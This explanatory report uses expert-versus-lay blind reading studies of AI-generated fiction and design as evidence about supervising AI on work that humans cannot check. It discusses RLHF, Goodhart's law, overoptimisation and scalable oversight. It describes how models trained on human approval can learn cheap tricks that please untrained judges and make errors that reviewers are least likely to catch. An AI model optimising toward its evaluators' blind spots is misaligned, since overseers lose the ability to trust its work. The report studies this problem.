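# Generative media judged by lay buyers, as evidence on optimising AI past its evaluators

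## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Generative media are texts, images, music and videos that an AI model produces and someone offers to an audience or puts on sale. Most people who choose among them are lay judges, meaning buyers, voters or paid raters with no training in the craft. Some writers on AI see this market as an early, real case of a problem they expect elsewhere, when humans have to supervise AI work that they cannot check. If developers and buyers keep whatever pleases a judge, and the judge misses part of what makes the work good, that part may stop improving or get worse.

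Two short passages, both imitating the American novelist Tony Tulathimutte, tell how a 31-year-old man named Kant comes out as gay in an email to family, friends and colleagues, braces for disaster and gets heart emojis instead. A writer from a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programme in creative writing wrote one, and OpenAI's GPT-4o generated the other from the same instructions. The human version is plain and full of embarrassing detail. In the generated version, Kant's subject lines are like tarot cards, the weeks after the email stretch out like overcooked spaghetti, and the closing sentence explains that this was a hero's journey with no villain. Three expert judges with MFA training read the passages without knowing which was which, and all of them picked the human one. One objected that the generated passage's last line only repeats what the narrator has already said, another complained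 of clichés, and the third thought the plainer passage gave a clearer picture of Kant because of its restraint.

The pair comes from an experiment in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). Across all the pairs in which the models worked from instructions alone, experts tended to judge the AI's passage worse written, while college-educated general readers tended to judge it better written. On a scale where 1 means no preference and higher numbers favour the AI, the experts' preference was 0.13 and the general readers' was 1.82. In this report, the judged quality of a passage is the general reader's verdict on it, and its hidden quality is the part that experts detect and lay judges miss or misweigh.

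### From comparisons to changed output

A generative model is a program that learns from examples how to produce text, images or music. For text, developers feed a large neural network a vast amount of writing and adjust its weights (internal numbers) until it predicts well which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. To write, the model predicts a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Image and music models use different methods but also depend on large collections of existing work. This stage of training does not favour good writing over bad, so a model that predicts web pages well will continue a badly written page with more bad writing.

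Developers therefore add preference training, which adjusts a model so that people rate its output higher. The main form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the classic account of it for chatbots is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team, at OpenAI, first hired 40 contractors to write sample answers to requests, and trained GPT-3, the company's language model at the time, to imitate those answers. Then the contractors ranked the model's outputs for about 33,000 requests, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer. In the last step, the language model answered about 31,000 requests, the reward model rather than a person scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to favour answers that scored well.

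The reward model boils many comparisons down to one number per text. In the usual formulation, if passage A has the score r(A) and passage B the score r(B), the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores mean an even chance of being preferred, a lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of two points means 88. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the choices raters made. Suppose seven raters in ten prefer the passage with the tarot cards. The best-fitting scores put it about 0.85 points ahead, and the next round of training pushes the language model towards tarot cards. The three who disagreed only reduce the size of the lead, so their reasons are lost even if they were the three with literary training. In *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, the essayist Gwern complains that so-called preference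 learning mostly predicts mass popularity, and that researchers who notice disagreement between raters tend to dismiss it as noise.

Comparisons are also only relative. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) points out that the standard set-up gives a rater no way to reject both passages when both are poor. A reward model can therefore predict raters' choices very well without indicating whether the chosen text was good.

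The method worked by its own standard, since the contractors preferred the answers of a retrained model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Raters who had supplied no training data preferred the retrained models at about the same rate. Ouyang and colleagues said they had fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and did not claim to have captured "human values" in general. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues have since built reward models for fiction in the same way, training them on 43,827 pairs of stories from Reddit, a forum where anyone can post and vote.

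### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A reward model's score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something people want but cannot measure directly. Votes, sales and exam marks are proxies too. Goodhart's law is that a proxy tends to become a less reliable measure of what it stood for once people use it as a target. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975.

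A school exam illustrates how coaching can make a sign of quality less reliable. In May 2026, Scott Alexander's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, published in Astral Codex Ten, quoted a Kenyan writer's memories of preparing for the national English composition paper. Pupils learned to open with a proverb, kept lists of "wow words", and never wrote simply that a character walked somewhere. A rich vocabulary is probably a fair sign of wide reading among uncoached children, but it mainly reflects drilling once every class teaches it. Alexander adds that these candidates had limited English and were under pressure to impress markers whose English was also limited. He thinks the same constraints produce AI prose.

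Optimising for a proxy can help. On tasks such as summarising a text, the models that Ouyang and colleagues trained on contractors' preferences made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. The harm comes from overoptimisation, which means optimising for a proxy so far that progress on the real aim stops or reverses. Where that point lies depends on how the proxy and the aim are related, which researchers have studied mathematically.

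### Supervising work one cannot check

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI on work that the supervisor cannot fully check unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task needs. The problem can also arise because an AI agent may work faster than anyone can review. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) compares three proposed remedies by the role each gives people. In debate, AI systems argue for and against a claim, and a person judges the arguments instead of the underlying task. In recursive reward modelling, further reward models do parts of the judging, with human judgement as the ultimate reference. In step-by-step checking, a reward model scores each stage of the reasoning, which suits mathematics, where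 a step has a checkable answer, better than open-ended work. These methods are still largely at the research stage. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

### The argument in four premises

The argument from media to supervision has grown up in pieces. Astral Codex Ten has the media part. Alexander supposes that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned to write fiction from the ratings of people with minimal training, and so picked up "a few cheap tricks that work well on untrained readers". Gwern, in *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, extends the worry from prose to values, and fears a lasting "ChatGPTese of morality", a simplified caricature of what people care about. On the supervision side, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues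 (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that training on human approval concentrates an AI's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Put together, the argument runs:

1. Lay buyers miss or misweigh qualities that experts reliably detect.
2. Lay judgement does most of the selecting, both of generative systems and of their products.
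3. Strong selection of this kind leaves those qualities unimproved or makes them worse.
4. People who supervise AI on work they cannot check are in the same position as the lay buyers.

Therefore what happens to generative media is evidence about what will happen under such supervision.

The conclusion depends on the four ideas in different ways. If the third is false and the others are true, the media market is still evidence about supervision, but it is reassuring, because the hidden qualities improved despite years of selection by weak judges. If the fourth is false, the market may be as bad as its critics think and still have no bearing on supervision.

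**Do lay buyers miss something?** Blind tests would support this claim if experts agreed with one another and lay judges departed from them in a consistent direction. If experts disagree among themselves as much as anyone does, it is hard to maintain that there is a quality for lay judges to miss. A deeper objection is that both groups may see the same features and want different things. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander treats bad taste as the overuse of easy tricks that nearly everyone likes at first and that people with long exposure to a form find irritating. He doubts that their irritation should outrank his small daughter's joy in a song about a train. He also imagines a superintelligence to which the best human art looks tacky, and which admires only a sphere with variations in texture too fine for any human to perceive. He sees no reason why people should then give up their own art.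 If experts are merely jaded, lay buyers are not missing a quality in the sense the argument needs. A useful test would be to point out a fault to lay readers before they have had time to tire of it, and see whether they change their minds.

**Who does the selecting?** Lay judgement can shape generative media through preference training and through market selection, in which the products buyers choose stay on the market and become more common, even if no one retrains a model. Training records, public leaderboards and sales figures all provide evidence. The premise would be in doubt if companies mostly paid experts to do the rating, or if editors and retailers filtered out most generated work before buyers saw it. It would also be weaker if good writing came chiefly from the books a model trains on. There is some sign that it does. When Chakrabarty and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on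 individual authors' complete works, with no raters involved in the training, the experts came to prefer its passages to those of the trained writers.

A gap between expert and lay opinion cannot show that selecting for lay approval lowers hidden quality, because that quality may have been low from the start. The most direct evidence would be an experiment that raised lay approval in stages while experts' scores for the same outputs stayed level or fell. Cases where hidden quality rises with approval because the same skills serve both, or falls for an unrelated reason such as a flood of cheap copies, would count against the premise. In *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, Gwern is alarmed by the problem but blames neglect and thinks it is fairly easy to fix. Suno, whose model generates songs, released a better lyric writer after its early lyrics made its songs worse, and the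 image company Midjourney added controls that let users escape its house style. Such repairs count against the idea that lay selection must ruin the product, but they depended on somebody noticing the problem. Suno's heaviest users had already been writing their own lyrics, and a supervisor of very advanced AI may have no such users to learn from.

The best support for comparing a supervisor to a buyer is the resemblance to an experimental design called sandwiching, which Bowman and colleagues took from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model that knows more than they do, without expert help, and experts check the result only at the end. Bowman and colleagues consider the non-experts' position analogous to the one everybody will be in with more capable models. A market in which lay readers choose and MFA graduates can check afterwards is a roughly similar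 arrangement on a much larger scale.

But supervisors, unlike a person choosing a paperback, can hire specialists, take their time and use other AI systems. In a trial by Bowman and colleagues on difficult multiple-choice questions, people who could question an unreliable AI assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. Bowkis and colleagues, also writing about supervision, challenge the comparison more directly. They distinguish tasks that people judge well without clear criteria from tasks that people systematically misjudge, and they put writing in the first group. If they are right, book sales are a poor guide to supervising safety research. The blind reading results suggest that whether people judge writing well may depend on who is judging, and Bowkis and colleagues themselves recommend experiments on tasks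 that experts find easy to judge and non-experts find hard.

The comparison could also fail because supervisors are worse off than buyers. Expert readers can point out what the public missed in generated fiction, but there may be no such experts for the work that is hardest to verify. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, met this difficulty in 2026 when it built a test of how well AI judges research proposals in AI safety. It had to treat human judgement as the correct answer, but found that humans often disagree, so it focused on cases where they agreed.

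## What it means for buyers to be unable to judge quality

People who complain that the public "can't tell" good work from bad may mean any of four things. Not all four support the first premise, that lay buyers miss what experts detect or give it the wrong weight.

### Four ways of failing to judge

A listener who assumes that a band recorded an AI-generated song is wrong about its origin but may be right about how good it is. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, note that human writing can come across as slop, the popular word for low-quality AI output, and that some AI writing does not. One of their examples is a human-written news article with the slop-like passages marked in red. Hidden quality could decline even if every buyer recognised AI work and nobody minded it. If no buyer could recognise it but everyone preferred the better-made song, there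 would be little to worry about. Tests of whether people can detect AI therefore do not directly bear on the first premise.

Other buyers judge with so much noise that their choices are close to random. The trade magazine Quality Digest reports that consumers in blind taste tests routinely fail to pick out their preferred brands. A cola drinker who is loyal to one brand, but chooses it no more often than chance when the label is hidden, gives the maker almost no information about the drink. Random error of this sort slows selection down but doesn't push it towards worse work. If nine voters in ten choose between two song lyrics by tossing a coin, and the tenth always picks the better one, the better lyric still wins 55 per cent of the votes. A reward model trained on those votes would put it only about 0.2 points ahead, but more votes would make that estimate more precise.

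A judge can also be consistent but weight qualities wrongly, at least by an expert's standard. Suppose readers care about only two qualities, vivid imagery and economy. Passage A scores 3 for imagery and 1 for economy, and passage B scores 1 and 3. A lay reader who gives imagery 80 per cent of the weight rates A at 2.6 and B at 1.4. An editor who gives it 30 per cent rates A at 1.6 and B at 2.4. Both would give the same answer next week, and asking ten thousand more lay readers would only make the result for A look firmer. In the extreme case, a reader gives economy no weight because he does not notice when it is missing. The first premise depends on this kind of failing. The general readers in the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues probably had it, since random choices would not have favoured the AI's passages so clearly.

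Finally, some buyers cannot judge a product even after using it. If a small firm pays for a Korean version of its brochure and nobody in the office reads Korean, the brochure will look as good to them a year later as it did on the day it arrived. The first premise does not strictly require this lasting inability to judge, because a buyer may misjudge a novel at first and see its faults later. But it affects how long a mistake lasts. A reader who gets tired of overwrought similes by the third book can stop buying such books, while the firm has no reason to change translators.

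### What buyers find out, and when

Economists classify products by when buyers can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can assess before paying, from experience qualities, which a buyer can assess only by using the product. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which are expensive to judge even after purchase. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of a search good, wine as an experience good, and repairs and medical treatment as credence goods. Most products have qualities of all three kinds, so how a product is classified depends on which qualities matter most to the buyer.

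Economists use "credence good" in two senses. In the sense Dulleck and colleagues prefer, buyers do not know what they need but can observe whether they are better off afterwards. For example, a driver whose car runs again after the garage replaces the engine cannot tell whether a small adjustment would have fixed it. In the other sense, buyers know what they want but cannot observe whether they got it, as with tuna labelled dolphin-friendly. Human authorship resembles this second kind, because a buyer who wants a song by a person may never learn whether she got one.

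| Product | What a buyer can check before paying | What use reveals | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song | Nearly everything, if a streaming service plays the whole track | Whether it still pleases on the thirtieth hearing | Whether a person made it |
| Novel | The subject and the style of the opening pages | Whether the plot holds together and the ending satisfies | Faults the reader has not learned to notice |
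| Gardening manual | Layout, photographs and the range of plants | Whether the plants survive, a season later | Whether bad advice or bad weather killed the others |
| Translation into a language the buyer cannot read | Price, delivery date and layout | Very little | Accuracy, tone and fluency |

A song is therefore mostly a search good and a novel mostly an experience good. The manual is a mixture because the gardener, like the driver at the garage, sees the result but doesn't know whether another method would have worked better. The translation is the clearest credence good of the four. Its buyer could still hire a second translator to check the first, so "expensive to judge" describes the problem better than "impossible to judge".

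The distinction affects whether a market can correct itself. Dulleck and colleagues ran a laboratory market with 936 participants, in which sellers learned whether each buyer needed a cheap or an expensive product, while buyers saw only the prices. Letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before made little difference to the market's efficiency. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but sellers still often supplied inadequate products. Requiring sellers to supply an adequate product helped far more. In experiments on experience goods by Steffen Huck and colleagues, which the same paper reviews, both reputation and competition helped. This evidence suggests that the market should discipline bad novelists better than bad translators, although the experimenters fixed what each product was worth to a buyer, which nobody can do for a novel.

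Knowledge also changes what buyers get in real markets. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, cite a Swiss finding that an average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Buyers who fear being sold services they don't need may stop buying altogether, which is the kind of market breakdown George Akerlof described in 1970.

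Novels fit this scheme awkwardly. A reader who finishes one has seen every word, so the seller has hidden nothing from her. If quality means the pleasure of reading, she can now judge it fully. But if it includes the restraint that one expert admired in the human version of Kant's story, she can finish the book without learning that she missed it, which makes it a credence quality for her. Which description is better depends on whether the expert has noticed something about the book or simply likes a different sort of book.

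### Whether experts have any authority

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), defended expert critics without claiming that beauty is a property of objects. He begins with the sceptic's argument that a feeling about a poem refers to nothing beyond itself, so a thousand people can have a thousand different feelings about it without any of them being mistaken. But he observes that people find this principle plausible mainly when two works are close in merit, and abandon it when the works are far apart. Nobody, he says, takes seriously a critic who ranks the minor poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal.

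Hume argues that some qualities naturally please or displease people, and that people differ in how finely they perceive them. He illustrates this with a story from *Don Quixote*, in which two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a large barrel. Both say it is good, but one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

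The two tasters named different faults and both were right. Experts who give different reasons for disliking a passage may likewise be noticing different parts of the same problem. Hume thought the tasters' palates would have been just as good if nobody had found the key, but he admitted that it would have been harder to convince the bystanders. Some of the experts' complaints can also be checked by a doubter. Anyone can reread the generated passage about Kant and check whether its last line is redundant, as one expert complained, but restraint is harder to demonstrate.

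Hume's standard of taste is the joint verdict of only those critics who have sound sense, delicate perception, practice, wide experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. Freedom from prejudice also requires a critic to adopt the point of view of the audience the writer had in mind, so a literary novelist who marks down a romance for being a romance fails Hume's test.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* reports that readers have long objected that the argument of Hume's essay is circular, because it defines good art as whatever good critics approve and good critics as the people who approve good art. Hume can escape the circle by identifying good critics by his five marks instead of their verdicts. But somebody then has to decide whether a critic's perception is delicate enough or her comparisons apt, which seems to require another good critic. Hume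 replies that these are questions of fact, which people can argue about with evidence as they do other facts. This is a practical problem for blind reading studies, which usually select experts by credential. An MFA is decent evidence of practice and comparison, but rather weaker evidence of freedom from prejudice.

Someone who thinks that experts simply have a different taste can accept much of this. Hume describes a "florid and superficial" beauty that pleases at first but soon palls. He thinks the reader has discovered a defect, though on the view that Scott Alexander explores, the reader may only have become bored. On either account, experts and lay readers will disagree about a simile that compares long weeks to overcooked spaghetti. Hume also concedes that expertise has a drawback, since inferior work pains a person used to the best, while a crude painting can delight an untrained eye.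 He answers that delicate taste is the source of the finest pleasures and that everybody approves of it on meeting it, but this is a claim about human psychology that he mostly asserts.

Hume did not expect good critics to agree about everything. He allowed for innocent differences of temperament, age and culture, and suggested that the same man might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. Scholars still argue over how far this goes. Some take his true critics to be real people with unavoidable biases, and others take them to be ideal judges who never disagree. A reading experiment can use only real people, so some disagreement among its experts does not rule out a standard.

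Consumer sovereignty is the view that buyers' own choices settle what is worth producing. On this view, a reader who finishes a generated novel contented has lost nothing, and the MFA graduate's opinion is one more preference. The view works poorly for products when buyers' satisfaction depends on a false belief. The economics textbook chapter *Asymmetric Information* considers an insect repellent so weak that insects do not notice it. Buyers think they have come out ahead but have paid for nothing, and the sellers gain nothing either, because competition uses up their profits. A manual with the wrong planting dates and a mistranslated contract are like the repellent. A song is different, because someone can enjoy it without believing anything about it that could turn out to be false.

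Novels are again the difficult case. A contented reader might have liked another book more, which would be a real loss by her own standard. But the general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment saw both passages before choosing. A defender of the experts who says these readers missed something has to claim that they would choose differently after more practice or a little help. Hume thought so, writing that many people with only "a faint and dubious perception of beauty" can enjoy a fine stroke once someone points it out.

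Part of the argument would hold even if consumer sovereignty were right about novels. Experts might still reliably detect a property that lay readers ignore, and we could still observe in the market how selection affects it. But if that property disappeared, it would be wrong to call the loss a decline in quality.

### Testing the experts

The obvious way to test whether experts are responding to the work itself is to see whether they agree when they do not know who made it or what the other judges think. If they agree, they are probably responding to something in the work, though they may also have learned the same dislikes from the same teachers. Agreement between a poet and an editor of commercial thrillers would therefore be stronger evidence than agreement between two graduates of one MFA programme.

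Stability over time is another test of judgement. An experimenter can give a judge the same unlabelled passages six months apart, and if an expert reverses half her verdicts, they are mostly noise. Hume considered a much longer period, observing that Homer, who pleased Athens and Rome two thousand years earlier, still pleased Paris and London. No generated novel is old enough for Hume's test. Lasting fame is also imperfect evidence, because schools assign Homer to people who might not have chosen him.

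Researchers could best separate perception from boredom by pointing out a fault to lay readers before they tire of it, then testing them on new passages. Simple exposure is a weaker test, because a reader who dislikes the fiftieth florid simile may have learned to see its faults or may just be tired of similes. Some readers would change their answers just to please the teacher, so a second group should be taught an invented fault with equal confidence. If both groups change their choices equally, we would learn only that readers want to please the teacher. If the real fault has a larger effect and the effect lasts for weeks, the experts had noticed something that other people can also come to care about.

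### Where professionals agree

In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) applied the test of blind agreement to commercial design. They recruited 28 professionals from 13 countries through Contra, the network of freelance creatives that ran the study. The professionals judged web pages, desktop apps, advertising images, brand images and product videos without knowing which of four AI models had made each one. They chose between outputs in pairs, explained their choices, and rated every output from 1 to 5 for how well it followed the instructions, how usable it was and how it looked. The work came in three stages: first ideas, mock-ups and final refinements.

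The reviewers agreed more about whether an output followed the instructions than about whether it looked good. Illegible text and confused layouts bothered nearly everyone, but personal taste had more influence on how they judged competent outputs. One advertising image looked "editorial and stylish" to one reviewer and heavy and rather cheap to another, and its scores for visual appeal ran from 1 to 4. Judging by their comments on final advertising images, reviewers ruled out unusable outputs, chose among the rest mostly by how well each had followed the instructions, and used appearance to settle close contests.

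Hopkins and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 when judges' rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. For advertising images, agreement rose from 0.35 at the ideas stage to 0.44 for mock-ups and 0.55 for final refinements. Over the same stages, typography's share of the themes in the reviewers' comments rose from 3 per cent to about 34 per cent. For web pages, agreement fell from 0.48 to 0.29, then rose to 0.33. By the last stage all the models were producing pages that worked, and the reviewers increasingly gave personal preference as their reason.

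The researchers regard much of this disagreement as legitimate, and recommend that models reliably meet shared standards but let users steer matters of taste. Some of the disagreement may instead reflect how close the four models were in quality. Their average ratings for the final web pages all lay between about 3.9 and 4.4, and nearly equal things are hard to rank even when one is slightly better. Hume's remark about works that are close in merit applies here. Another of the researchers' measures, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Of the 60 values they calculated for individual models at each stage, 37 were below 0.2 and only four were above 0.5. With about five raters for each kind of work, any single value is unreliable, but so many low ones make it hard to speak of "the expert verdict" on AI design. No lay judges took part, so the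 results also cannot show whether the public would have noticed the bad typography just as quickly.

Shaib and colleagues found a similar split in prose between particular faults and overall verdicts. They first asked 19 people from writing, linguistics, philosophy and computing to define slop. Nine mentioned irrelevance, seven factual errors and seven repetition. The team grouped the answers into low usefulness (padding and irrelevance), poor information (factual errors and bias) and poor style (repetitive or formulaic structure, incoherence and unsuitable tone). Three copy-editors, each with at least 15 years' experience, then marked these faults in news articles and in short answers to search queries.

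The editors marked much the same places. Between 64 and 80 per cent of the passages they highlighted in the articles overlapped, depending on the pair. All three objected to an article that told readers twice about a "secret" code near the sell-by date. But they hardly agreed on which whole texts were slop. Their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.11 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance. Shaib and colleagues point out that kappa can look low when judges use a label infrequently, and the editors called about 36 per cent of articles slop. A measure designed to allow for that still gave only 0.07 to 0.21.

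Texts in which the editors marked more faults were more likely to get the label, with a correlation of 0.63, so the overall verdicts were not arbitrary. The editors also adjusted to the purpose of the text, as Hume thought critics should. Padding, irrelevance and tone mattered most in news articles, while factual errors and poor structure mattered most in short answers. The editors disagreed about some things that can be checked, as well as about style. On the measure that allows for infrequent labels, agreement was 0.75 for factual errors but only 0.15 for structure, a category that includes repetition.

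These results support the first premise better if hidden quality means specific faults an editor can point to, such as a false attribution or a paragraph that adds nothing, than if it means overall literary merit, which critics of AI writing sometimes have in mind. Even these faults are hard to detect automatically. When the team gave the editors' guide to three language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, the models called at most 8 per cent of texts slop, against 34 per cent for people, and their choices matched the editors' barely better than chance. A developer in 2025 therefore could not simply have replaced lay raters with a model following expert instructions.

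The editors may have looked more divided than they were because they had to say whether a text was slop after one reading, before marking any faults. Hume thought a first reading was too hurried to show how the parts of a work relate, and wanted critics to go through anything important more than once. The editors might have agreed more if they had given their verdicts after marking the faults. A buyer in a bookshop usually has to decide from a cover, a description and a few opening pages, which is less than the editors had.

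## How experts and lay judges rate generated writing, music and pictures

To find out whether lay judges miss what experts detect, researchers need to show both groups the same works and hide who made them. Chakrabarty and colleagues did this for literary prose, then improved the AI and repeated the test with both groups.

### Fifty authors and two kinds of reader

The researchers chose 50 authors, including Virginia Woolf, Ernest Hemingway, Han Kang and Sally Rooney. With five doctoral students of English literature, they prepared a brief for each author, with 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the new passage should contain. The 28 experts, almost all of them students or graduates of leading American MFA programmes, earned $75 for each passage of up to 450 words and had no time limit. The researchers gave the same briefs to OpenAI's GPT-4o,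 Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. This produced 150 pairs of passages, each with one written by an expert and one generated by a model.

Readers chose the better-written passage in each pair. In a separate task, they chose the passage closer in style to the author's original, which they could see as they judged. Three experts and 19 general readers judged each pair. No expert judged a pair that contained their own work, and the general readers came from a pool of 516 college graduates in Britain and the United States. Every reader had to explain each choice in two or three sentences, and the researchers excluded people who rushed or used AI to write their explanations. The experiment produced 10,920 judgements, including those from the second round.

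The results are odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If readers choose the AI's passage 58 per cent of the time, the odds for the AI's passage are 58 to 42, or 1.38, and the odds for the human passage are 42 to 58, or 0.72. The odds ratio is 1.38 divided by 0.72, or about 1.9. By the same arithmetic, an odds ratio of 5.42 means that readers chose the AI's passage about 70 per cent of the time, not five times in six. The table gives each odds ratio with the matching share of choices. "Fine-tuned" refers to the second round, in which the researchers trained the AI further on each author's books.

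| Passages and question | Experts: odds ratio (share choosing AI) | General readers: odds ratio (share choosing AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, better written | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Prompted AI, closer to the author's style | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Fine-tuned AI, better written | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Fine-tuned AI, closer to the author's style | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |

For the prompted passages, the style results may be better evidence that lay readers miss something than the split over quality is. People can reasonably want different things from prose, but taste matters less in deciding which of two passages sounds more like a third. The experts saw a clear difference in style, while the general readers, with the original beside them, were almost evenly divided.

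The experts also agreed with one another more than the general readers did. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is the improvement over chance agreement divided by the largest improvement possible. On writing quality, kappa was 0.41 for the experts and 0.08 for the general readers. Two experts gave the same verdict on roughly 77 per cent of pairs, where chance would have produced about 61 per cent. Two general readers agreed on about 55 per cent, where chance would have produced 51 per cent. On style, kappa was 0.58 for the experts and 0.10 for the general readers.

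One general reader's choice is therefore a very weak guide to another's. Some of the disagreement is probably carelessness and some is real variety of taste, which Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected. But the choices are more informative when pooled. If kappa is treated as the reliability of a single judge, a standard formula for pooled judgements gives 19 general readers a combined reliability of about 0.62, not far below the 0.68 for three experts. A developer who collects enough lay votes will get a fairly consistent result, and on these passages that result went against the experts' choice.

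The experts' agreement also calls for some caution, because they were all between 25 and 35, lived in the United States, had trained in similar programmes and were judging passages by their own peers.

### What happened when the AI improved

For the second round, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors as e-books and cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described what happened in each excerpt. The team then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn such descriptions back into that author's prose. They left the excerpts on which the test passages were based out of the training data, and checked that the models were not repeating the books word for word. Training a model and generating text with it cost a median of $81 per author.

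The experts now slightly preferred the AI's passages, choosing them 58 per cent of the time, with a margin of error from about 52 to 63. General readers, who had already preferred the AI's passages, chose them even more often. Both groups responded to the improvement, the experts more strongly, which counts against the idea that lay and expert tastes are opposed. If general readers had liked the prompted passages for the qualities that experts disliked, a change that won over the experts should have made the AI less popular with general readers.

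Besides the change in training, the first round covered 50 authors and three models, while the second covered 30 authors and only GPT-4o. Comparing results author by author removes part of this difference. On writing quality, the AI's share of choices rose for 24 of the 30 authors, with a median gain of 13 percentage points. These figures include all readers, but mostly reflect the general readers, who outnumbered experts by six or seven to one on each pair. The rise in lay approval was therefore not just a result of dropping the authors whom the AI imitated badly.

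Experts and general readers may have been responding to different things. Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, flagged 97 per cent of the prompted passages and 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. Experts chose a prompted passage less often the more machine-like Pangram rated it. The density of clichés explained about 16 per cent of that relationship, and almost none after fine-tuning. General readers did not penalise machine-like text in either round, so the lack of clichés was probably not why they preferred the fine-tuned passages.

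*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared how the same 28 experts and a group of 131 lay judges explained their choices. Lay judges mostly wrote about flow, organisation and clarity, and often said that a passage was easier to follow or had moved them without saying how. Experts wrote about narrative voice, a character's inner life, imagery and syntax, and whether these served the passage's meaning. The difference fits the idea that the two groups weigh the qualities of the same prose differently, but explanations are an imperfect guide to preferences because a reader can respond to syntax without knowing the word for it.

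The follow-up interviews make it hard to argue that the experts were only marking down work they recognised as AI-generated. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers and told them they had preferred some AI passages. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some began to doubt their own expertise. Several came to value writing for the process and intention behind it rather than for the quality of the result.

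All three models in this experiment date from 2024, and the companies have since replaced them several times. Much of the research published in 2026 still concerns output from that generation. Farrell (2026), in *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, gave 20 readers two stories by GPT-4o and one by the novelist Alberto Moravia without naming the authors. The generated stories did slightly better, but 20 readers and three stories are too few to establish much. The New York Times ran a blind quiz in March 2026 with more than 86,000 readers, 54 per cent of whom preferred the AI's passages. Chakrabarty and colleagues count it as independent support. However, the blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) points out that Claude, the AI model that wrote the generated passages, also chose the human ones, and that not all of those were especially good. The quiz also had no expert panel, so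 it is evidence only about lay preference.

### What the two groups look for

Studies of AI fiction have reached very different verdicts, and Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, suspected that this was due to differences between the readers rather than the texts. They pooled five earlier sets of ratings, covering 1,471 stories and synopses and 101 readers. For every text they measured 17 features, including sentence length, range of vocabulary, changes of mood and how predictable the wording was to a language model. Then, for each reader, they trained a small model to predict which of two texts that reader would rate higher, and noted which features it relied on most.

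Sorting readers by these features alone, with no information about who was an expert, produced two groups. Business students and paid online raters mostly fell into one, and critics and professional writers into the other. Literature students were split between them. For the mainly lay group, the most useful features were sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading. For the mainly expert group, they were variety of topics, sentence rhythm, range of rhetorical devices and handling of emotion. Texts that experts favoured tended to be less cheerful on average and to vary more in mood. The predictability of the wording mattered about equally to both groups.

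The lay and expert readers had read different texts, so this is not a direct measurement of how differently they weight qualities. The business students compared synopses by a small language model with synopses by ordinary people, and preferred the AI's 57.59 per cent of the time. In another of the datasets, critics and writers compared stories by three chatbots with stories from The New Yorker, and preferred the AI's only 2.16 per cent of the time. Part of that gap must come from the quality of the human writing. The apparent difference in weighting may also come partly from the datasets, since a feature can help to predict someone's choices only if it varies among the texts that person read. The experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues avoids both problems because everyone judged the same pairs.

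Marco and colleagues measured readers' judgements of how good the writing was, not of whether a person or an AI wrote it. They treat differences between readers as legitimate, and think there may be no universal standard of good writing that lay readers fail to meet.

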